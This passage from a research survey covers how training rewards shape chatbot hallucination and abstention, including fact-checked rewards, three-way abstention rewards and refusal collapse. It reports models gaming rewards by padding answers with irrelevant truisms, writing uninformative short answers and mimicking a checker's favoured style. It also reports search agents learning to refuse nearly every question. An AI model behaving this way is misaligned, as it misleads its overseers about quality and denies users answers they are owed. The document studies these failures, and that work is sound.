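Some developers have acted on the idea anyway. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched Llama 3's instruction-training examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google reported that including refusals in Gemma 2's training data improved the model's factual accuracy. Neither practice shows how many of a finished chatbot's false answers come from demonstrations. None of these experiments tested a leading 2026 model with web search or long reasoning.

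To settle the question, researchers would need to train a large pretrained model on a realistic mixture of demonstrations, for as many passes as a developer would normally make. They would sort the factual requests by whether the model can already answer them correctly, then prepare several versions of the set, matched for style and length. One version would state only facts the model can already supply, and another would include many it can't. Two more would have equal numbers of "I don't know" replies, given in one to questions the model can't answer and in the other to questions a human writer can't answer.

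They would then count right answers, errors and abstentions separately for known and unknown facts. Interference would cause new errors on known facts. A learned habit of guessing would cause more invented answers and fewer abstentions on unknown facts, and the placement of "I don't know" would change the result. They would also have to put each version through the same reinforcement learning afterwards, because a difference that disappeared at that stage would matter little to the chatbot's users.

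## Does rewarding checked facts remove the errors?

If raters can't reliably notice false statements, a developer can check answers against outside sources and base the reward on the result. This would supply the source of truth that OpenAI lacked in 2022, at least for questions with documented answers.

The first attempts to reward checked facts still relied on human raters but gave them evidence. In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted pages in its answers, so raters could compare a claim with its source instead of researching it themselves. DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, supported its answers with word-for-word quotations. In both projects, a reward model learned from the raters' choices between answers.

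In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues replaced the raters with an automatic checker. It scored the model's answers for accuracy, and the team trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Lin and colleagues also used automatic checks to build preference pairs for FLAME. Both teams collected their pairs in advance, so nobody checked the new answers the model gave during training. Later researchers used automatic checkers in reinforcement learning to score new answers as the model produced them.

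### From a long answer to a reward

*FactCorrector* (2026) describes a checker that works in four stages. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Adam Kalai is a researcher at OpenAI. He was born on 10 September."

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, here one about the job and one about the birthday.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "He" with "Adam Kalai".
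3. A search tool finds passages that bear on each claim.
4. An evaluator compares each claim with the passages and decides whether they support it.

Speed matters, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries. VeriScore, a checker that looks claims up with Google Search, originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by checking many claims at once. They then used the results in this reward:

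reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the sources support. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms.

If an answer about Kalai contains ten claims and only the birthday is wrong, the first term is 9/11, or 0.82. Leaving out the birthday raises it to 9/10, so the reward discourages the false date. But when a user asks only for the birthday, "I don't know" contains no claims and scores 0 on the first two terms, the same as a wrong date. A right date scores 0.5 on the first term. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" for accuracy and detail, even if the checker judges every date correctly.

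### Accurate answers to a different question

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that a model can raise its accuracy by making fewer claims, since it is easier to produce one safe fact than fifty. This happened in the first stage of their own training, when they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the most accurate of ten answers to each prompt. The share of claims supported by sources rose from 45.0 to 55.9 percent, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

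Reinforcement learning then caused a different problem. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column gives GPT-4o's comparison of each model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
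| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone made the answers less relevant without reducing the number of true facts in them. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details were available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

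The formula helps explain this. Adding a claim raises the first term, on average, whenever the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the term's current value. If the term is 0.45, a claim with a 50% chance of being supported will raise it on average. A truism that is almost certain to be supported will do so in nearly any answer, whether or not the user asked about it.

Adding the preference term largely solved the problem and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Even so, almost a third of the final model's claims were unsupported. The researchers did not have people check these figures, and they used VeriScore for both training and testing, although they ran it with different models.

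Irrelevant facts have proved hard to remove. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran several training methods and found that, for every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims. One of the rewards it examined had a relevance term, but the term was too weak to matter, and the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims.

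Other researchers have changed what a claim is worth. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) charges a fixed price ε for each claim:

reward = Σ_k (z_k − ε)

Here z_k is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 if it is not. A claim with probability p of being correct adds p − ε to the reward on average, so including it helps only if p is greater than ε. The penalty ε works like the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Without it, any claim with some chance of being correct would raise the average reward, and the model would add many doubtful claims. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) instead gives each training question its own list of the information a good answer should cover.

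### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole answer a single reward instead of counting claims. This Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved passages, and 0 if it finds any. One wrong date in a page of correct facts reduces the reward to 0, and adding truisms doesn't raise it.

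They applied it to Qwen3 models that had already completed their normal training, using real users' prompts. For each prompt they saved up to ten web pages in advance, and the checking model read the eight most relevant passages. They compared the result with four alternatives:

- demonstration training on the most accurate of eight answers
- preference training on pairs of more and less accurate answers
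- reinforcement learning with a language model's rating of overall quality
- reinforcement learning with VeriScore's share of supported claims

These are the results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Further training | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | Average score on ten tests of other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| Demonstrations | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 |
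| Preference pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

Comparing the quality rating with the two fact-checked rewards comes close to directly testing the view that the reward measures approval instead of truth, because the starting model and training algorithm were the same and only the reward changed. Rewarding quality made long answers slightly less accurate, while rewarding checked facts cut the error rate by more than a third. However, a language model gave the quality ratings, and human raters might have noticed more or fewer errors.

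The all-or-nothing reward worked on biographies mainly by removing claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The reward encourages this because an answer with fewer claims is more likely to be free of errors. If each claim independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims has a 4 percent chance of containing no errors, and an answer with 14 claims has a 23 percent chance.

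On short questions the model learned to abstain. PopQA asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when it was unsure, and the published rates imply these results:

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA | After | 18% | 27% | 55% |
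| GPQA | Before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA | After | 44% | 28% | 28% |

After the training, the model gave 44 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions on PopQA and about two fewer right ones. On GPQA, it gave 22 fewer wrong answers and about five fewer right ones. When the researchers told it to answer every question, its accuracy on PopQA was 20.6 percent, compared with 20.2 percent before the training. Rewarding checked facts had therefore taught the model to leave out what it didn't know. It lost no knowledge in the process but gained almost none, so it would need more pretraining or search to supply the missing facts.

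An abstention contradicts no source, so it earns the full reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. A guess earns 1 only if it is right. Even a model with a 99 percent chance of getting Kalai's birthday right would therefore have a higher expected reward for saying "I don't know". The penalty for moving away from its starting point keeps the model answering, and the weight of that penalty was critical. At 0.001, one test model collected the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the weight prevented this.

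Other skills declined little. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges replies to general requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas training with VeriScore's share of supported claims cut it to 42.2. The smaller Qwen3 model also changed little, with its average on the ten tests falling from 58.7 to 58.2. The scores stayed stable partly because the researchers stopped training if a version of the model lost more than 10 percent on any of the tests.

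### A customer-support agent

Both experiments trained models to answer from memory. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent that looks up company rules and customer records, then answers questions about a bank's referral bonuses. They could train it on thousands of past replies from human operators, but the agent's sources didn't fully support about a quarter of the factual claims in those replies, often because the operator had seen a customer record that the agent couldn't. Copying such replies would have taught the agent to state things it couldn't know, which is the problem Leo Gao described in 2021.

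The team therefore used only the supported claims from operators' replies, and used them as a list of what a good answer should cover. The core of the reward was:

p · (0.3 + 0.7c)

Here p is the share of the agent's claims that its own retrieved evidence supports. c measures how much of the operator's supported content the answer covers, adjusted for whether the answer meets the customer's need. Because p multiplies everything else in this formula, an answer with no supported claims scores zero on it, even with full coverage. The full reward also included a bonus for looking things up and penalties for breaking company rules.

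On 500 past conversations, the team compared this agent with a copy trained to imitate a stronger model's answers:

| Result | Imitation | Checked reward |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations answered in text | 60.2% | 88.9% |
| Text answers flagged for hallucination | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Responses that met the customer's need | 80.4% | 71.5% |

The agent trained with the checked reward answered more often than the agent trained by imitation and made fewer errors per answer, but it was worse at giving customers what they wanted. Across all conversations, it produced almost as many errors, with flagged answers in 7.6 percent of conversations compared with 8.2 percent for imitation. The difference was this small because the imitating agent more often asked a question or passed the customer to a human instead of answering.

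The team's other trials show the same conflict between accuracy and usefulness. With a reward for p alone, the judge flagged 24.8 percent of answers, and 61.8 percent met the customer's need. With a reward for coverage alone, the judge flagged 76.7 percent, and 86.8 percent met the need.

The error rate depends on the judge. The 8.6 percent figure comes from GPT-5.5, which counted broken company rules as well as unsupported claims. Three other AI judges put the rate between 1.5 and 9.5 percent, but all of them ranked the agent above the imitating copy. Human assessors who reviewed live conversations agreed, finding unsupported claims in 0.6 percent of the agent's answers and 5.0 percent of the copy's.

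### When an answer key increases invention

Most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses mathematics and programming problems, where software can easily check the result. The reward is usually the same right-or-wrong grading that most benchmarks use, so declining to answer never scores better than guessing.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this kind of training affects how often models decline to answer. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They then gave the models unanswerable questions, such as a word problem with a key number missing, and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. One Qwen model declined 30 percent of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other models also declined less often after training.

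The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for declining to answer those. After this training, the same Qwen model declined 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems and 99 percent of a set of unanswerable questions outside mathematics, such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy on school-level problems fell from 90 to 85 percent. Two of the other models responded similarly, but the smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of its training.

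The experiment shows that whether a model invents an answer depends more on the reward for abstaining than on reinforcement learning itself. It is weaker evidence about ordinary facts, because all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have done just as well. A question about Kalai's birthday also differs from one about aliens because it has an answer, which the model may or may not have learned.

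Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, claimed more broadly that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning makes models hallucinate more. They compared six reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length, and the reasoning model did worse in every pair. However, four of the six had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, a form of demonstration training, and had not gone through reinforcement learning themselves. OpenAI's o1 is also a counterexample in Li and Ng's own results, since it did better than GPT-4o on all three of their hallucination tests.

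Their explanation starts from how rarely a model may find the right answer. If it succeeds with probability p and earns nothing otherwise, most attempts teach it nothing and a few produce a large change. Relative to the square of the average update, the variance is:

(1 − p) / p

This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time and 99 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, so learning becomes erratic on hard questions. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward and gets no signal to change. This argument better explains why an answer key might leave a false birthday uncorrected than why new errors would appear. To explain the new errors, Li and Ng argue that the search for rewarded answers forces the model to keep its guesses varied. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several studies in which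 reinforcement learning made models' answers less varied.

Li and Ng's results support a narrower version of their claim. They added a reward for each sentence of the model's reasoning: 1 if a supplied Wikipedia passage supported the sentence, −1 if the passage contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems answered 58.4 percent of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, up from 38.2 percent, and also improved in mathematics. In a separate comparison, training on the same mixture but rewarding only final answers gave worse results on a hallucination test and a mathematics test.

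### Why studies of reasoning models disagree

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that the outcome depended on which training stages a model had gone through. Four models trained first on demonstrations of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning all answered more factual questions correctly than their counterparts. Models trained with only one of these stages mostly did worse.

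Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Three of the teams compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same pretrained model:

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on SimpleQA | 23.8% | 28.5% | Yao and colleagues |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 76.8% | 79.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 53.0% | 45.2% | Li and Ng |
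| Supported claims in long answers | 55.0% | 44.7% | Chen, Kulikov and colleagues |

R1 looks better on the first two measures and worse on the other two, but these results don't contradict each other. Reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact it has learned, which raises the number of correct short answers. The same model may decline to answer less often, or add more doubtful detail in longer answers. Yao and colleagues counted only correct answers, so we can't tell from their figures whether R1 also gave more wrong ones.

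The comparisons differ in other ways too. For one of their four successes, Yao and colleagues tested a single Qwen3 model with its reasoning switched on and off, which measures the effect of reasoning before an answer rather than the effect of training. One of the failures was a model trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations, whose accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45.4 to 15.5 percent. The researchers found that models of this kind tend to repeat a flawed line of reasoning, or to reach one answer in their reasoning and then give another, and neither fault means that the model has lost the fact.

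Longer reasoning does not seem to be the main reason that reasoning models hallucinate more. In *PhantomBench* (2026), they hallucinated more than other models overall, but giving them more room to reason did not raise the rate. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested newer models on artificial worlds in which every fact is known. Between no reasoning and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5's error rate stayed at 4.8 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2 to 8.1 percent.

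### Errors a checker can and can't reach

Rewarding a model for checked facts reduces errors most in specific claims that reliable sources cover and agree on, such as the year a law passed or the author of a well-known paper.

The all-or-nothing check can't catch a false claim that no retrieved page contradicts. If no page gives Kalai's birthday, an invented date passes. A checker that required support for each claim would reject the invented date, but it would also reject the true one. Chen, Asai and colleagues avoided the worst cases by discarding prompts for which they found fewer than three usable pages, so their training questions covered topics that people have written about.

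Facts about recent events are harder to check because the evidence can go out of date. A developer who checks answers against web pages saved before training will reward answers that match those pages, even if the facts have since changed. Running a new search for every answer fixes this during training, but the facts the model has memorized will still go out of date afterward, so the model would need a search tool to stay current.

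When sources disagree on a point, the checker's verdict can depend on which passages the search returns. If the reward rule penalises any contradiction, an answer that takes either side may earn no reward, so a vague answer that takes no position is safer. The model could also learn to describe the disagreement, but only if the checker accepts that description as correct.

Misleading answers can pass every check. For example, a biography that lists a scientist's three retracted papers but omits a hundred sound ones contains no false claim. Most checkers judge claims one at a time, and *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that this ignores how the claims depend on one another. Its stricter standard also requires each claim to follow from what came before. This catches gaps in an argument, but a consistent answer to the wrong question would still pass.

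Finally, the checker makes mistakes. Stoianov and colleagues tuned theirs to miss as few unsupported claims as possible, then tested it on 100 examples. It found 90 percent of the unsupported claims, but a third of its warnings were false alarms. A chatbot can learn to exploit such mistakes during reinforcement learning, just as it can learn to exploit a reward model's. When Chen, Asai and colleagues had the checking model rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, the chatbot learned to write in the style that the checker scored highly.

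*FARCA* (2026) tries to limit the damage by estimating how reliable each verdict is and adjusting the reward to match. It also applies the reward to the words that state each claim, so one doubtful verdict doesn't affect the whole answer. This should help when a verdict rests on weak evidence, but is less likely to help when all the retrieved pages repeat the same falsehood.

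## Can a model learn to decline only what it would get wrong?

If "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer, a model learns to guess. The Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward scored "I don't know" the same as a right answer, so only a separate penalty stopped the model from declining every question. A three-way reward scores abstention between a right and a wrong answer, usually with 1 for right, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong.

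With these scores, answering beats abstaining on average only when p, the model's probability of being right, is above one half. Developers can move this break-even point by changing a, the reward for abstaining:

answer if p > (1 + a) / 2

Raising a to 0.5 moves the break-even point to 75 percent, and lowering it to −0.5 moves it to 25 percent. With any such threshold, even a well-calibrated model declines some questions it would have answered correctly, and a model whose confidence poorly predicts whether it is right declines more of them.

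### How sampled answers become a training signal

Most recent experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same question, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight replies to the question about Kalai's birthday, two of which are "I don't know". The advantages depend on how many of the other six are right:

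| Replies in the group | Right date | "I don't know" | Wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right, 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 2 abstentions, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4 right, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

The model becomes more likely to abstain when its replies contain more wrong dates than right ones, and less likely when they contain fewer. It never has to state its confidence, because the mix of replies serves as an estimate of p. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model would learn nothing from a group with no right date, because all eight replies would get the same score.

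### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this reward on two chat models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. The team, mostly from Meta and the University of Virginia, released the work in 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, and two sets that require combining several facts, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A larger language model graded the answers.

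These are the averages over the four tests when the models answered from memory:

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
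| Qwen | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

For every hundred questions, Llama gave about one fewer correct answer and about 33 fewer wrong ones than the original model. If it had declined the same number of extra questions at random, it would have given about 13 fewer correct answers. Qwen gave four fewer correct answers and 48 fewer wrong ones.

The loss is larger when measured against the copies trained with a right-or-wrong reward, which had otherwise the same training but no reward for abstaining. Compared with them, Llama lost about six correct answers and Qwen ten. This is the fairer measure of the loss because it includes answers the model could have learned to give. But some of those answers were lucky guesses, and the copies that gave them also made 43 to 58 more errors per hundred questions.

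The results were similar when the models could read retrieved documents. Llama's correct answers rose from 37.7 to 44.4 percent and its wrong ones fell from 54.1 to 18.8 percent. The right-or-wrong copy reached 52.2 percent correct, so caution reduced correct answers by about eight per hundred questions.

On CRAG questions that almost no version of Llama could answer even with documents, the three-way model abstained 84.5 percent of the time and got the rest wrong, while the right-or-wrong model got nearly all of them wrong.

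Other training methods did worse. A copy of Llama trained with what the paper calls RLHF answered 57.8 percent of questions wrong from memory, more than the original model. The team also tried R-Tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations matched to its knowledge. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the training answer with "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong. R-Tuning lowered Llama's wrong answers to 33.5 percent, but it also lowered its correct answers by 12 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model abstained 91 percent of the time, although the original model had solved 83 percent. The three-way model solved 85 percent and abstained on 3 percent.

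Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining and tested Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and 1.1 right ones. Raising it to 0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones, so about 63 percent of the answers the model gave up in this second step were correct. That is close to what the formula predicts, since the questions it stopped answering should be those on which it is between 50 and 75 percent likely to be right.

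Wei and colleagues concluded that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. But their main score, right answers minus wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0, so under both the reward and the score, answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If the score also gave half a point for an abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2.

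### When training collapses into refusal

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the three-way reward less dependable in *KARL*, where they applied it to the same two models but trained them on NaturalQuestions. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. With larger batches, it still lost accuracy early in training.

They call this the "abstention trap". Early on, most of the groups that affect how often a model abstains contain only wrong answers and abstentions, as in the example with no right date. Abstaining therefore repeatedly gets a positive advantage before the model has had time to improve its answers. Once every reply in every group is an abstention, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

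The two teams' results for the three-way reward differ a lot. On NaturalQuestions, Wei and colleagues found that it left Llama's share of correct answers almost unchanged, at 43.8 percent, and lowered Qwen's from 27.7 to 23.5 percent. In the KARL experiments, Llama's share fell from 38.7 to 34.9 percent and Qwen's from 23.0 to 11.9 percent. The reward was the same, so the training questions and settings must account for much of the difference.

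A search agent can learn to refuse nearly every question even when the reward for refusing is tiny. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search Wikipedia and answer questions that need several facts. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small amount for refusing. When refusing earned nothing, the agent answered 49.3 percent of questions correctly. When refusing earned 0.05, the agent refused 99.9 percent of questions and answered none correctly.

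With those rewards, refusing should earn more on average than answering only if the chance of being right is below 5 percent. The formula for the advantage helps explain why the agent refused far more often. The size of the refusal reward matters only in groups that include a right answer, because in other groups dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. With six wrong answers and two refusals, for example, each refusal has an advantage of 1.73 whether refusing earns 0.05 or 1.

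Zhang and colleagues add that refusing is easier than searching, because an untrained agent has to make several good searches to reach an answer but can refuse at once. When they trained the agent on 5,000 examples of searches by a stronger model before reinforcement learning, the collapse disappeared. That agent refused 24 percent of questions when the reward for refusing was 0.2 and 44 percent when it was 0.8. The risk of collapse therefore seems to depend heavily on how often the model succeeds when reinforcement learning begins.

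A small experiment from January 2026 fits this pattern. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Granite model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical exam questions with four options, to which they added "I don't know". They kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3: right / wrong / abstained |
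|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At a reward of −0.5, abstaining gave neither model an advantage over guessing, since a random choice among four options is right 25 percent of the time. When the reward for abstaining rose from −0.25 to 0, Granite, the weaker model, went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on 78 percent of questions. As a result, it gave 31 fewer correct answers and 40 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

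Qwen3 changed more gradually. At the highest reward, it gave about 13 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones than at the lowest. But before any of this training, when given the option to abstain, it answered 65.4 percent of the questions correctly and 27.3 percent incorrectly. Compared with that baseline, it did poorly at the highest reward, losing 17 correct answers to avoid 17 wrong ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, though the jump in Granite's abstentions is too large for that.

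### When a model never tries abstaining

Training can also fail to teach a model to abstain at all. Goldberg warned that reinforcement learning can't encourage abstention in a model that never abstains, and this problem occurred in several of these experiments.

Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on mathematics problems without answer options. The original model abstained on 0.03 percent of them. At that rate, eight replies to each of 8,000 training problems, or 64,000 in total, would include about 19 abstentions. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model solved 66 percent of the problems, got 34 percent wrong and never abstained.

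The team then tried Goldberg's remedy. They first trained the model on demonstrations in which a random 30 percent of the answers were "I don't know", then lowered the reward for abstaining to −0.5 during reinforcement learning. This model solved 35 percent of the problems, got 26 percent wrong and abstained on 39 percent. Jha and colleagues count this as a success because the original model, with the option to abstain, had got 46 percent right and 54 percent wrong. But the version trained without the demonstrations had learned to solve far more problems. Compared with that version, this model gave only eight fewer wrong answers per 100 problems and 31 fewer correct ones.

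In the KARL experiments, a model first trained with a purely right-or-wrong reward stopped abstaining entirely, and no later reward for abstaining restored the behaviour. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had worked for Shi and colleagues in mathematics but was unreliable for the search agents. When 30 percent of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent that had learned from demonstrations refused less than 2 percent of test questions, while one trained from scratch refused 52 percent.

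### Rewards that follow the knowledge boundary

A fixed reward treats an abstention the same whether or not the model could have answered, but the reward can instead depend on the question. Wei and colleagues tried this using the labels from their 256 sampled answers, giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on any question the model had always got wrong. This slightly worsened their main score, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge boundary moved during training.

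Gao, Huang and colleagues update the boundary as training goes on, using the replies the model has just written:

- If at least one reply in the group is right, right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
- If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

To avoid the trap, they train in two stages. In the first, half the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, which gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score of 0, so a group without a right answer has no effect. The other half use the new reward, which keeps some abstentions in the mix. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. The results for Llama on NaturalQuestions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions absent from the training data, were:

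| Training | NaturalQuestions: right / wrong / abstained | BioASQ: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |

KARL gave more correct answers than the original model on both tests and removed most of the wrong ones. It gave 14 fewer correct answers per hundred than training with the right-or-wrong reward on NaturalQuestions, and eight fewer on BioASQ. For Qwen, the losses were 11 and 18. KARL therefore reduced the number of correct answers lost to caution, but much of that loss remained.

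Part of KARL's advantage over the fixed reward comes from answering more often. On NaturalQuestions it gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones, so it is better only for users who think a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On BioASQ that threshold is 3.4, so the improvement is clearer.

KARL also sets a low bar for deciding that a model knows an answer. If any reply in a group is right, the reward treats abstaining as no better than an error. A model with a 10 percent chance of getting a question right will produce at least one right answer in 57 percent of groups of eight replies. On questions with four options, pure guessing would produce one in 90 percent of groups. The rule works better for birthdays, because eight random dates will include the right one only about 2 percent of the time.

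Zhang and colleagues set the refusal reward from an estimate of how often the agent succeeds. Before the main training, a version of the agent that never refuses attempts each training question, which gives an estimated success rate p. The starting reward for refusing is then:

refusal reward = 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

The constant γ, called the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.2, the reward for refusing is 0.45 on a question the agent almost never gets right and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. Refusing is then worthwhile only when p is below about 25 percent, compared with 50 percent when γ is 1. During training, the program compares the actual refusal rate with the rate these estimates imply. If the agent refuses too often, the program lowers the reward for refusing, to as low as −1, and if it refuses too rarely, the program raises it.

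These are the averages over three tests, with γ set to 0.2 for the adaptive reward:

| Starting point | Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| From scratch | Adaptive | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| After demonstrations | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| After demonstrations | 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
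| After demonstrations | Adaptive | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The adaptive reward prevented the collapse. Per hundred questions, it led to 16 to 20 fewer wrong answers, but also 3.4 fewer correct ones when the agent was trained from scratch, or 2.3 fewer when it was trained after demonstrations. The comparison with the fixed reward of 0.2 is the most informative because both agents made nearly the same number of errors, but the adaptive one gave four more correct answers by choosing better which questions to decline. At stricter settings, that gain shrank to about one correct answer.

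Some users may lose more answers than others. Zhang and colleagues point out that language models tend to know less about minority cultures and topics documented mainly in less widely used languages. A reward based on past success could teach a model to refuse questions about them more often, including some it could have answered.

### Two released models on AA-Omniscience

All these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The AA-Omniscience test shows how commercial models, which are much larger, balance answers and abstentions. Its net score uses the same values as TruthRL's reward. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed easier questions, added new ones and corrected faulty ones.

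In full, the formula for the test's hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

If A is the percentage of correct answers and N is the net score, the percentage of wrong answers is A − N, and the hallucination rate is (A − N) / (100 − A).

Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting answered 79 percent of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies a hallucination rate of 12/21, or about 57 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51 and 63 percent.

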